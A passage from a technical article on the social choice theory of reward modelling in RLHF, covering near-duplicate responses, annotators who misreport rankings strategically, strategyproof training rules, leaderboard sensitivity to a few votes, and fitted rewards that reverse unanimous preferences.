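|r′(y) − r′(y′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every existing response z.

Near-duplicates must get almost the same reward, and adding one must not change the existing rewards much. This requirement assumes that the data match the share of the population that prefers each response in a pair, because when data are scarce, even a duplicate can add useful information.

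Standard Bradley–Terry training with a penalty on large rewards fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example in which 40% of people favor D, then E, then F; 30% favor F, then D, then E; and 30% favor E, then F, then D. Each person makes some random errors. The table shows the share of people who prefer each row's response to each column's, counting a response against itself or an exact copy as half a win.

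| Response | Against D | Against E | Against F | Average | Average with a copy of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| E | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| F | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Adding a copy of F moves first place from D to E. F usually loses to E but narrowly beats D, so counting F twice helps E. The copy is at distance zero from F, so no choice of ε can satisfy the definition. A developer could merge exact copies before training, but merging near-duplicates requires a cutoff, and two responses slightly farther apart than the cutoff would still count separately.

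### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose to keep all the responses and weight them by how distinctive they are. Imagine the set of all possible responses as a region of space. The weight w(y) is the fraction of that region that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. Training then minimizes

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y≻z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²,

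where the first sum runs over all pairs of sampled responses and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards.

One example of the weights places responses at three corners of a square. The upper-right response has a weight of 0.375. When another is added close to it, the two weights are 0.025 and 0.395. The split is very uneven, but the combined weight of 0.42 is close to the original, and the other two responses lose little. Opponents in a crowded part of the space therefore have about as much influence together as a single response there would. The resulting rewards follow a weighted Borda order, in which each opponent counts according to its weight. If D, E and F each have a weight of one-third, and F shares its third with the copy, D stays first.

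Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to near-duplicates. The proof assumes that each person's reward changes only slightly between nearby responses and that people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, so their choices between near-duplicates split almost evenly. The clumsy paraphrase in the running profile breaks these assumptions, because all five annotators prefer the original. If A has a weight of 0.5 and B and C have 0.25 each, the weighted win rates are 55% for A and 57.5% for B, so B still comes first. Weighting reduces B's lead but doesn't restore the order the annotators gave before they saw C.

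The weights also depend on the developer's choice of embedding, distance measure and boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues observe that this replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding when responses count as close. An embedding might place "a basic income would help the economy" near "a basic income would not help the economy" because the sentences share most of their words. These opposing answers would then share one weight. The embedding might also place a short and a long version of the same argument far apart, so that they would count as two distinct answers.

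Weighting responses by volume makes the loss approximate what training would minimize if the sample covered the whole space evenly, including parts that correspond to text no model would write. A strange response with no close neighbors can therefore get a large weight and strongly affect the order of better ones. Unweighted training is instead biased toward responses that beat whatever the sampled model writes most often. That could suit a developer who wants to improve on that model's current answers, but the target changes whenever the model does.

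Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini generated the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training. Under weighted training, the average rewards for the three topics changed little. Other choices of space gave similar results. The researchers designed the case to expose the problem and say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice.

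Where several people have ranked the same responses, as in CoVal, a developer can leave out one response at a time and recompute the order of the others. This checks for the problem without requiring a choice of distance. In the running profile, it would show that the order of A and B depends on C. The developer would then have to read C to judge whether it provides information about A and B or only repeats one of them.

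## How annotators can gain by misreporting

In the running profile, two of the five annotators rank B≻C≻A, and B wins because they place C above A. Suppose they like the balanced answer B best but actually prefer the one-sided answer A to the vague answer C, so their true ranking is B≻A≻C. If both report this ranking, A wins the Borda count by 8 points to 7. If both report B≻C≻A instead, A loses two points and B wins 7–6.

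| Method | Honest rankings | After two annotators move A to last place |
|---|---|---|
| Borda points | A 8, B 7, C 0 | A 6, B 7, C 2 |
| Bradley–Terry scores | A ahead of B by 0.41 | B ahead of A by 0.31 |
| Plackett–Luce strengths | A 0.60, B 0.40, C 0 | A 0.32, B 0.53, C 0.15 |
| Majority comparisons | A beats B 3–2 and C 5–0 | A beats B 3–2 and C 3–2 |

Voting theorists call this tactic burying. The two annotators lie about how A compares with C, which helps B because the first three methods score a response partly on its results against all the others. They have no need to lie about A and B, because their votes for B over A already count in full. A still wins every majority comparison.

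A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Borda isn't strategyproof even in this small example. If only one of the two annotators buries A, A and B tie at 7 points. If the developer breaks ties at random, B then has an even chance of winning instead of none.

Burying has a larger effect in longer rankings. An annotator who honestly ranks B first and A second gives B a lead of one Borda point over A. Moving A to last place raises that lead to three points with four responses and to eight with nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked. Asking for pairwise choices doesn't prevent this, since the annotator can still choose a worse response over A when that pair comes up.

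The three annotators who prefer A can retaliate by reporting A≻C≻B. Borda then gives A 6 points, C 5 and B 4, so C, the vague answer, finishes second although all five annotators truly rank it last. Plackett–Luce ties C with A for first, at a strength of 0.40 each. In a larger group where A's supporters made up 55% instead of 60%, Plackett–Luce would put C first if both sides ranked the other's favorite last.

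The developer can't tell from the rankings alone whether the two annotators detest one-sided answers or are burying A. Asking them again wouldn't help, because an annotator who was misreporting deliberately would give the same false answer twice, and the developer would mistake it for a stable preference.

### Why a different rule does not solve the problem

Choosing the Condorcet winner would have prevented the two annotators from gaining by misreporting, but it can reward burying in other profiles. Suppose six annotators rank A≻B≻C, nine rank B≻A≻C and five rank C≻A≻B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 11–9 and C 15–5. If the nine bury A by reporting B≻C≻A, C beats A 14–6 and the majorities form a cycle. If the developer then uses the Kemeny ranking, the nine get their favorite, B, in first place, because that ranking overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's 11–9 win over B.

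Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a rule for picking one winner from people's rankings is always manipulable if at least three alternatives can win and the result depends on more than one person (as stated in Mossel and Rácz, 2011, *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*). A rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, somebody can get a winner they truly prefer by changing only their own ranking. Nobody has a reason to lie if a dictator picks the winner, or if the vote is between two responses and extra support never hurts a response.

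The theorem covers rules that pick a single response, whereas a trained policy samples its answers from a probability distribution. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. According to the summary in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either follows one fixed person or chooses between two fixed alternatives.

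For example, a developer could draw two of the three responses at random and let a randomly drawn annotator choose between them. Each response then wins with probability proportional to its Borda points. With honest rankings, A wins with probability 8/15 and B with probability 7/15. If the two annotators bury A, the probabilities become 6/15 for A, 7/15 for B and 2/15 for C. The lie moves probability from A to C, which the two annotators like less, so they are worse off.

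Burying helps an annotator when the developer strongly favors the highest-scoring response, as RLHF does when β is small. With InstructGPT's β and full optimization, honest rankings would multiply the odds of A against B by hundreds of millions, while burying A would shift the odds heavily toward B.

The original theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile, which could be a rare curiosity. Mossel and Rácz therefore assume that every profile is equally likely and that the rule differs from every nonmanipulable rule on at least a share ε of profiles. For n voters and m alternatives, they prove that the share of manipulable profiles is at least

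ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · m¹⁶⁶).

This number is far too small to be a useful estimate, and they did not try to find the best one. It matters because it falls as a power of n and m rather than exponentially. A rough calculation for Borda gives a better estimate. When people rank at random, the gap between the two leading totals typically grows with √n, while one person can change it by only a few points. The chance that one person can change the winner therefore falls roughly as 1/√n. This chance is small with thousands of annotators per prompt, but not with the 17 or so in CoVal.

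### Whether manipulation is too hard to compute

Some theorists hoped that people would vote honestly if a successful lie was too hard to compute. In a Borda count, one person can easily find such a lie by ranking their favorite first and the others in reverse order of their current scores. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, proved that the problem becomes NP-hard for two people acting together, even if they know everyone else's rankings.

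Two manipulators must coordinate how they rank their candidate's rivals so that none of them gets too many points. In an example from Davies and colleagues, four candidates have 3, 4, 5 and 0 points, and the manipulators support the last. Two first places, worth 3 points each, bring that candidate to 6, so the others can receive at most 3, 2 and 1 more points. One manipulator can give them 1, 2 and 0 points and the other 2, 0 and 1. All four candidates then tie at 6, which counts as a success for the manipulators. The simple method, which builds one ballot at a time, needs three manipulators. With many candidates, it can be very hard to find two rankings whose points add up to the required totals.

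However, NP-hardness describes only the worst cases. Davies and colleagues tested a quick method that gives the largest remaining scores to the candidates with the most room for them. It found the smallest possible coalition in 99% of about 32,500 random elections with up to 128 candidates, and did equally well when voters' rankings were correlated. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (*The Geometry of Manipulation*, 2009) likewise conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely" for rules that treat all alternatives alike. They prove that even randomly reshuffling four neighboring places in one ballot succeeds with a probability that is not vanishingly small.

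The hardness result matters even less in annotation, where rankings are short. With four responses, two annotators who both rank the same favorite first have only 36 pairs of ballots to choose from. Lack of information is probably a greater obstacle, because annotators usually work alone and don't see one another's rankings. They may not need to see them, though, because anyone who reads a firm answer, a balanced answer and a vague one can guess which two are the serious contenders.

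### What strategyproof training can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze annotators who want to influence the final policy. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that annotators can answer as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

One paper shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences can be manipulated. One of these methods fits a reward function for each annotator and maximizes a conservative estimate of the total. In a version of the paper's example adapted to answers, one annotator values only clarity and another only caution. A mixed answer scores 0.5 on both, while a blunt one scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on caution. If both annotators report honestly, the mixed answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator also pretends to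 dislike caution as much as the second likes it, caution cancels out and the blunt answer wins. The first annotator's utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

One strategic annotator can also make the policy much worse for everyone else. In the worst case, this annotator claims an extreme preference for a feature nobody cares about, because the response with the most of that feature also has a little of something the annotator really wants. The others all prefer a different response, but so weakly that the false claim outweighs their combined preferences. Total utility then drops from almost the maximum to almost zero.

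This proof concerns a method that adds up the strengths of people's preferences. In a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons, one of k annotators can change each pairwise share by at most 1/k if everyone labels the same pairs. But most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label, so there was no second label to contradict a false one.

Making the training method fully strategyproof can lose just as much utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Suppose each of five annotators values a different favorite at 1, values a shared second choice at 0.99, and gets almost nothing from any other response. A method that follows one annotator, whether fixed or drawn at random, gives an average utility of about 0.2,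 while the shared second choice would give 0.99. Rules that choose between two fixed responses do badly when both are poor. The loss would be much smaller if the annotators' favorites overlapped.

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept that annotators will still have a small incentive to lie. Their method fits each annotator's weights separately by maximum likelihood and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. Suppose five annotators give one feature weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 5. The average is 0.8 and the median is 1, so the feature counts in a policy's favor under either. If the second annotator reports −20 instead of −1, the average falls to −3, but the median stays at 1.

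The argument requires that the policy can raise or lower each feature independently. Then only the sign of each median weight matters, and an annotator can't flip it in their favor by lying. Real features of text often conflict; for example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. Estimation errors can also flip a sign, which is why the method is only approximately strategyproof. With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), and it is larger if the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

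If annotators are honest, the loss in average utility is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n).

The second term grows with the number of annotators, so each annotator must supply many comparisons for the bound to be useful. CoVal's participants each gave at most 20 rankings of four, which yield 120 pairs. With 1,000 participants and a single feature, the second term would be about 91 before constants, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

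The first term also relies on the assumption that the median of many annotators' weights is close to their average. This holds if the weights are spread symmetrically. But if one annotator in five gives a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −0.1, the average is 0.12 and the median is −0.1, however many annotators there are. Using the median then protects the policy against exaggeration, but it also removes the influence of people who really do care more.

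### Deciding one query at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a family of strategyproof methods. They too assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, but they set aside estimating it from noisy labels. They treat deployment as a list of queries, each offering the model two responses. On each query, each method uses only which response each annotator prefers, and an extra vote for a response must never make the model less likely to choose it.

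Every such method is strategyproof. An annotator's total utility is a sum over queries, and a vote on one query affects only that query's term, so the honest vote is always best. In the running example, the two annotators prefer A to C, and voting for C over A could only make the model more likely to give C when the choice is between A and C.

Both groups avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by splitting the decision into separate two-way choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues split it by feature, and Wojtowicz and colleagues by query. This restriction is substantial for a chatbot, which can write an enormous number of answers to one prompt. When three or more answers compete for the same place, the argument for honest voting on each pair no longer applies.

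Random dictatorship belongs to the same family. The developer draws one annotator, with probabilities fixed in advance, and uses the model that suits this person best. On average, this is equivalent to choosing each response with a probability equal to its share of the vote, so the model would give A on 60% of queries that offer A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that answers partly at random can give everyone the same expected utility as the draw, or come as close to it as desired.

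These methods give up information about how strongly people feel. In the earlier example where one person in five strongly prefers A and the rest slightly prefer B, A has the higher average utility, but majority voting always chooses B and random dictatorship chooses it 80% of the time. Both therefore do worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over a coin toss, and prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible gain.

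The loss was limited in four collections of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and it was smaller where larger majorities agreed. In the language-model data, which came from 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship still left some people worse off than a coin toss would, but so did ordinary RLHF and maximizing average utility. The researchers estimated everyone's preferences from existing choices, so these results measure how much is lost by using a strategyproof method, not how much people lie.

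Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof method if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the model faces the same queries in training and deployment. This result is consistent with the burying example because the two cases use the scores differently. Their model chooses between two offered responses with the fitted probabilities. If it faced random pairs from the running example, it would choose A, B and C with the same probabilities as the lottery described earlier, and burying would leave the annotator worse off. Burying helps the annotator when the developer uses the scores to search for the best of all the responses.

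Annotators who sometimes choose the response they like less can gain by exaggerating their preference. Someone who would naturally pick A 62% of the time does better by picking it every time. This manipulation is mild because the annotator always names the response they prefer, but it gives weak preferences as much weight as strong ones.

Payments are another possible remedy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several schemes, including output agreement, which rewards annotators for giving matching answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical. Paying for matching answers could also encourage annotators with minority views to hide them.

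### Strategic annotators, attackers and careless raters

Annotators can supply false labels for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

| Person | Aim | Typical labels | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic annotator | A model closer to their own preferences | False only where lying pays | A rule that removes the gain from lying |
| Attacker | Damage, or promotion of a product or model | Anything, possibly from many accounts | Identity checks, vote limits, methods that tolerate some false data |
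| Careless rater | Finishing quickly | Close to random | More labels, attention checks |

Carelessness does the least harm to the order of responses. If a tenth of the labels are random, a pairwise share of 60% becomes 59%, and every other share moves toward 50% in the same proportion. With enough balanced data, the Borda and Bradley–Terry orders stay the same, although the gaps between scores shrink. A strategic annotator concentrates false labels on the strongest rival of their favorite response, which is why two people could reverse the order in the example. An attacker may have no sincere preference among the responses, so a guarantee that annotators do best by reporting their true preferences offers no protection.

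### How few votes can change a Bradley–Terry ranking

Bradley–Terry scores can be sensitive to a few labels. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks language models by scores fitted to visitors' votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a search through a set of 57,477 votes for the most influential ones. Removing two of them changed which model came first. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to one ranked below fortieth. Such upsets have a large effect because the fit responds to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one.

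*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports needing five removed votes, three reversed votes or nine added votes on the same data. The figure for added votes is the best guide to manipulation, since a voter can't delete other people's choices. Across the paper's datasets, making the change large enough to separate the two models' confidence intervals took about 13 times as many alterations on average. Thirty random alterations barely affected the overall order.

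These results show mainly that the leading models were so close in score that a tiny change could swap them. MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also has only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

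Cheating is feasible, although sensitivity to chosen votes doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. They also cite one by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. When models are closely matched and data is limited, even careless votes can change the order.

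### Evidence that people act strategically

Kleine Buening et al. and Wojtowicz et al. work out what annotators could gain by lying, but they don't measure whether paid annotators lie. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested a related question in five experiments. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI system.

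According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of its own researchers' work, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who believed they were training AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. The change persisted after the researchers told them the training had ended.

This is good evidence that people alter their choices to shape an AI system, and that some will pay to do so. It is weaker evidence about annotation, because the participants made choices about money instead of ranking responses, and had no opponents' rankings to overcome. They may also have been expressing a sincere view of how an AI system should behave. Treiman found the direction of the change encouraging, but warned in WashU's account that "other people might have different agendas."

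Paid contractors also have a reason to rank by their employer's views instead of their own. The screening for InstructGPT's labelers, for instance, rewarded agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so applicants had a reason to guess what the researchers would say. The incentive to steer the model is probably stronger in public exercises such as CoVal, where the subjects are contested and few people rank each set of responses. A developer could test for such steering by telling a random half of the participants how their rankings will affect the model. If people in that half ranked their favorite's main rival last more often than the other participants did, they would probably be burying it.

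## Unanimous preferences that a fitted reward function can reverse

All five annotators in the running profile prefer B to C, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above C. It must do so when each response has its own free score. Anyone who prefers C to a third response also prefers B to it, so B's pairwise share against every opponent is at least as high as C's. B therefore has the higher Borda score, and the fit ranks responses in Borda order.

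A reward model must score responses that nobody has ranked, so it uses one function with shared parameters instead of fitting a separate score to each response. Halpern and colleagues point out that changing a parameter to raise one response's reward therefore changes other rewards too. The fitted ranking is then no longer guaranteed to match the Borda ranking, and it can place a response below one that everybody likes less.

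### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case. Each response y has a list of d numbers, its feature vector x_y, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ · x_y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Training chooses only the weights θ, as when a developer freezes the language model and trains only the new last layer. Developers often train the rest of the language model too, so Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case.

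A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight produces one ranking and a negative weight the reverse, so the other four rankings are impossible. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights, so a linear reward can produce any one annotator's ranking, but it may still be unable to produce the ranking that the majority prefers.

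They test rules against two axioms, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, and some weights produce it, the rule returns that ranking. The majority ranking in the running profile is A≻B≻C, but Bradley–Terry puts B first, so it violates the second axiom even when the scores can vary independently. It violates unanimity only when the scores are tied together.

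### A linear fit that reverses a shared preference

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear fit can violate both axioms under a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their proof uses six responses. Nasipuri and colleagues note that one weight vector in the proof is incorrect, but a correct one can replace it. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) observe in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four responses are enough.

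In a four-response version, the features are how firm a stance an answer takes and how much evidence it gives. M′ is M edited to be slightly less firm and give slightly more evidence. Two annotators care four times as much about evidence as about firmness, and rank K≻L≻M′≻M. A third dislikes firmness and ignores evidence, and ranks M′≻M≻L≻K. All three prefer M′ to M.

| Response | Firmness | Evidence | Linear Bradley–Terry reward | Borda points | Linear fit to Borda points |
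|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 0.860 | 6 | 5.95 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0.542 | 5 | 5.06 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.50 |
| M′ | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.004 | 5 | 3.49 |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives firmness a weight of 0.32 and evidence a weight of 0.22, so it ranks M above M′. Only the comparison between M and M′ shows that the first two annotators care more about evidence. In the other five comparisons, the features differ by at least 40 times as much, so those comparisons largely determine the weights. The fit also violates majority consistency, because it doesn't produce the majority ranking, K≻L≻M′≻M, even though weights of 1 for firmness and 4 for evidence would.

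The same problem arises with Borda points. M′ earns 5 points and M only 2, but a developer who wants to score new answers must train a model to predict the points. The linear model with the smallest squared error predicts 3.50 for M and 3.49 for M′. Their feature vectors are nearly identical, so the model has to give them nearly identical scores, and the small difference depends on K and L.

The reversal does little damage in this example. At InstructGPT's β, fully optimized training would raise the odds of M against M′ by about 23%. If the edit were five times as large, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank the two correctly. The published proofs also rely on near-duplicates, so they establish that unanimity can fail, but not that it fails badly.

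### Why some comparisons dominate the fit

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause in an example with one annotator, three responses and a limit on the size of the weights. In a numerical version, the responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator's own weights are 0.5 and 1. The annotator therefore values a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and ranks them a≻c≻b.

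Training must choose weights whose squares sum to one (a norm of 1). It minimizes

log(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + log(1 + e^(−(1.1θ₁ − 0.1θ₂))) + log(1 + e^(−0.1(θ₂ − θ₁))),

where the terms stand for a over b, a over c, and c over b. Each term is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. Putting all the weight on the first feature lowers the first two terms to about 0.3. No permitted weights can lower the third below 0.62, because b and c have such similar features. The best weights are 0.998 and 0.055, which give a reward of about 1 to a, 0 to b and −0.09 to c. The model ranks b above c, although the only annotator prefers c.

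The reversal depends on the limit on the weights' norm. Without a limit, training could keep scaling up the annotator's own weights, which would order every pair correctly and drive the loss toward zero. In this example, the correct order returns once the permitted norm exceeds about 4.3. By then, the model's predictions about a are confident enough that most of the remaining loss comes from the comparison between b and c.

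When annotators disagree, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. If some prefer K to L and others prefer L to K, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a large penalty from one side's comparisons, which keeps the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a finite "budget". Comparisons have more influence on how training allocates this budget when the two responses have very different features, or when many pairs differ in the same mix of features.

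Differences that are common across training pairs could matter more in practice than near-duplicate answers. Suppose everyone prefers an answer about basic income that cites the correct cost to one that cites a wrong cost. If few training pairs differ in this way, while thousands differ in length and tone, the fitted weights will mostly reflect length and tone. A slightly longer answer with the wrong figure could then get the higher reward.

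Hollender and Kraiczy focus mainly on methods such as Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. They treat each principle as a voter. A handful of principles will all agree on a pair far more often than a large group of people will, so unanimity matters more in practice for these methods. A violation would give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

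### Whether a more flexible model helps

A reward that depends on the features in a more complicated way can still violate both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. For degree d, their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for a quadratic, and three annotators, two of whom share the same ranking. Two of the responses are nearly identical, and all three annotators prefer the same one. The other responses are placed so that only one polynomial of the permitted degree gives them their best-fitting scores, and that polynomial decreases in the direction that everyone prefers. The preference between the two nearly identical responses affects the fit too little to correct this.

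They prove a similar result about unanimity for small neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). The number of responses in their example grows roughly with the cube of the number of hidden units. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models, if the architecture is fixed and the parameters are bounded.

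These proofs fix the model first and then choose responses on which it violates unanimity. For a given set of ranked responses, a flexible enough model could reproduce the free scores and restore unanimity within that set. This would guarantee nothing about new responses, which are most of what a reward model scores during reinforcement learning.

Richer features might also help, since two responses with identical features must get the same reward, even if everyone prefers one of them. But Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that telling more responses apart can also expose majority cycles that no reward can reproduce. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into a part due to coarse features and a part due to inconsistent preferences. In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part fell and the second rose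 as they added features, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

This is weak evidence for keeping features coarse. If the richer features include the coarser ones, a model that uses them can reproduce the coarser model's scores, so the lowest achievable total loss on the same data cannot rise. An increase probably comes from how Dong and colleagues fitted the scores.

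### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Changing the data can restore unanimity for a linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealized data set in which comparisons cover every direction equally and all feature differences have the same length. If at least two annotators' weights point in different directions, a Bradley–Terry fit to this data satisfies unanimity even for pairs that nobody compared.

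The proof is geometric. With such even data and a fixed norm, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that annotator's own weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fitted weights misordered a pair on which everyone agrees, rotating them toward the direction everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. That would lower every annotator's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

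Evenly spread directions are not enough if the feature differences vary in length. A developer can fix this by scaling each difference to length one before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not work out how many comparisons would be enough.

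Majority consistency still fails with perfectly even data. If 60% of annotators share one set of weights and 40% share another, the axiom requires the model to rank every pair as the 60% do. The fitted weights lie somewhere between the two sets, so the model reverses the majority's preference on some pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable in such cases.

### Building the axioms into the rule

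Ge and colleagues first tried penalizing the model only when it disagrees with a majority. This satisfies majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote also fails unanimity, because it treats a 5–0 result the same as a 3–2 result. When no weights produce the majority ranking, the rule must reverse some majority preference, and in some profile that preference is unanimous.

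Their solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and consider only weights that order all of those pairs correctly.
2. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority.
3. For first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score, and choose the first one that some permitted weights can rank at the top.
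4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. In the four-response example, K has a Copeland score of 3, L has 2, M′ has 1 and M has 0. Weights of 1 and 4 produce this order, so the rule returns K≻L≻M′≻M and corrects the reversal.

The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if more than half of the annotators do, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. However, the rule violates reinforcement, the axiom about pooling groups, which scoring rules satisfy. It also changes the order of pairs other than the unanimous ones. In the running profile, it would put A first if the features allowed it, because it follows majorities instead of Borda scores.

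Ge and colleagues present the rule as theoretical and do not test it against existing training methods. The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority winners, which a developer could estimate from samples. It also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights. If that assumption fails, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous pair, in which case the rule returns nothing.

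Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption by giving each ranked response a small correction of its own, its slack s_y. The reward becomes θ · x_y + s_y. A single linear program finds the weights and corrections that minimize the total size of the corrections, Σ|s_y|, subject to

θ · (x_a − x_b) + s_a − s_b ≥ η

for every pair in which the rule must rank a above b. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and η is a small minimum gap between the two rewards. A solution always exists, because large enough corrections can produce any ranking.

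The required pairs are the majority preferences, including the unanimous ones. If they contain a cycle, the method orders the responses by how many majority votes they lose, fewest first, and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has fewer losses.

Only responses that people have ranked have corrections, so the model must score new responses with the weights alone, which may still reverse required pairs. A second program therefore adds a penalty to the objective for each required pair whose gap under the weights alone falls below η. A larger penalty generally leads to fewer reversals by the weights and larger corrections.

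Nasipuri and colleagues tested the second program on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on group deliberation. In each group, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups and represented each statement with 768 features from a frozen text encoder. Weights from a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.51% of required pairs, while those from the second program reversed 1.39%. The paper reports this as a 16.12% reduction in violations, but the difference is in percentage points. For unanimous pairs, the share reversed fell from 2.24% to 0.44%.

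Results with fewer features are less favorable:

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, slack program | All required pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | All required pairs reversed, slack program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 17.5% | 1.4% |

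In tests with 100 groups and 25 to 100 features, ordinary Bradley–Terry and the slack program, which is designed to protect unanimous preferences, were within about 1.3 percentage points of each other on unanimous pairs. With 500 groups and 150 to 500 features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences. A likely reason is that the slack program applies the same penalty to 3–2 and 5–0 preferences, while Bradley–Terry counts every annotator's vote. When the weights cannot satisfy every pair, the slack program may reverse a unanimous preference to satisfy two narrow majorities. A developer who cares most about unanimity could give unanimous pairs a larger penalty.

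The researchers also calculated the percentages on the same pairs they used for fitting, and they report no test on new statements. With 768 weights and 2,000 statements, the program may have partly memorized the rankings. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has ranked, and the program's advantage on those is unknown.

### How often this happens in large reward models

The 2.2% figure is the most direct measurement in these papers, but it comes from a linear model on frozen features. None of the papers measures how often a full-size reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Such a model usually adjusts its features during training, so it should be able to fit the ranked pairs more closely, but the theorems do not give its failure rate.

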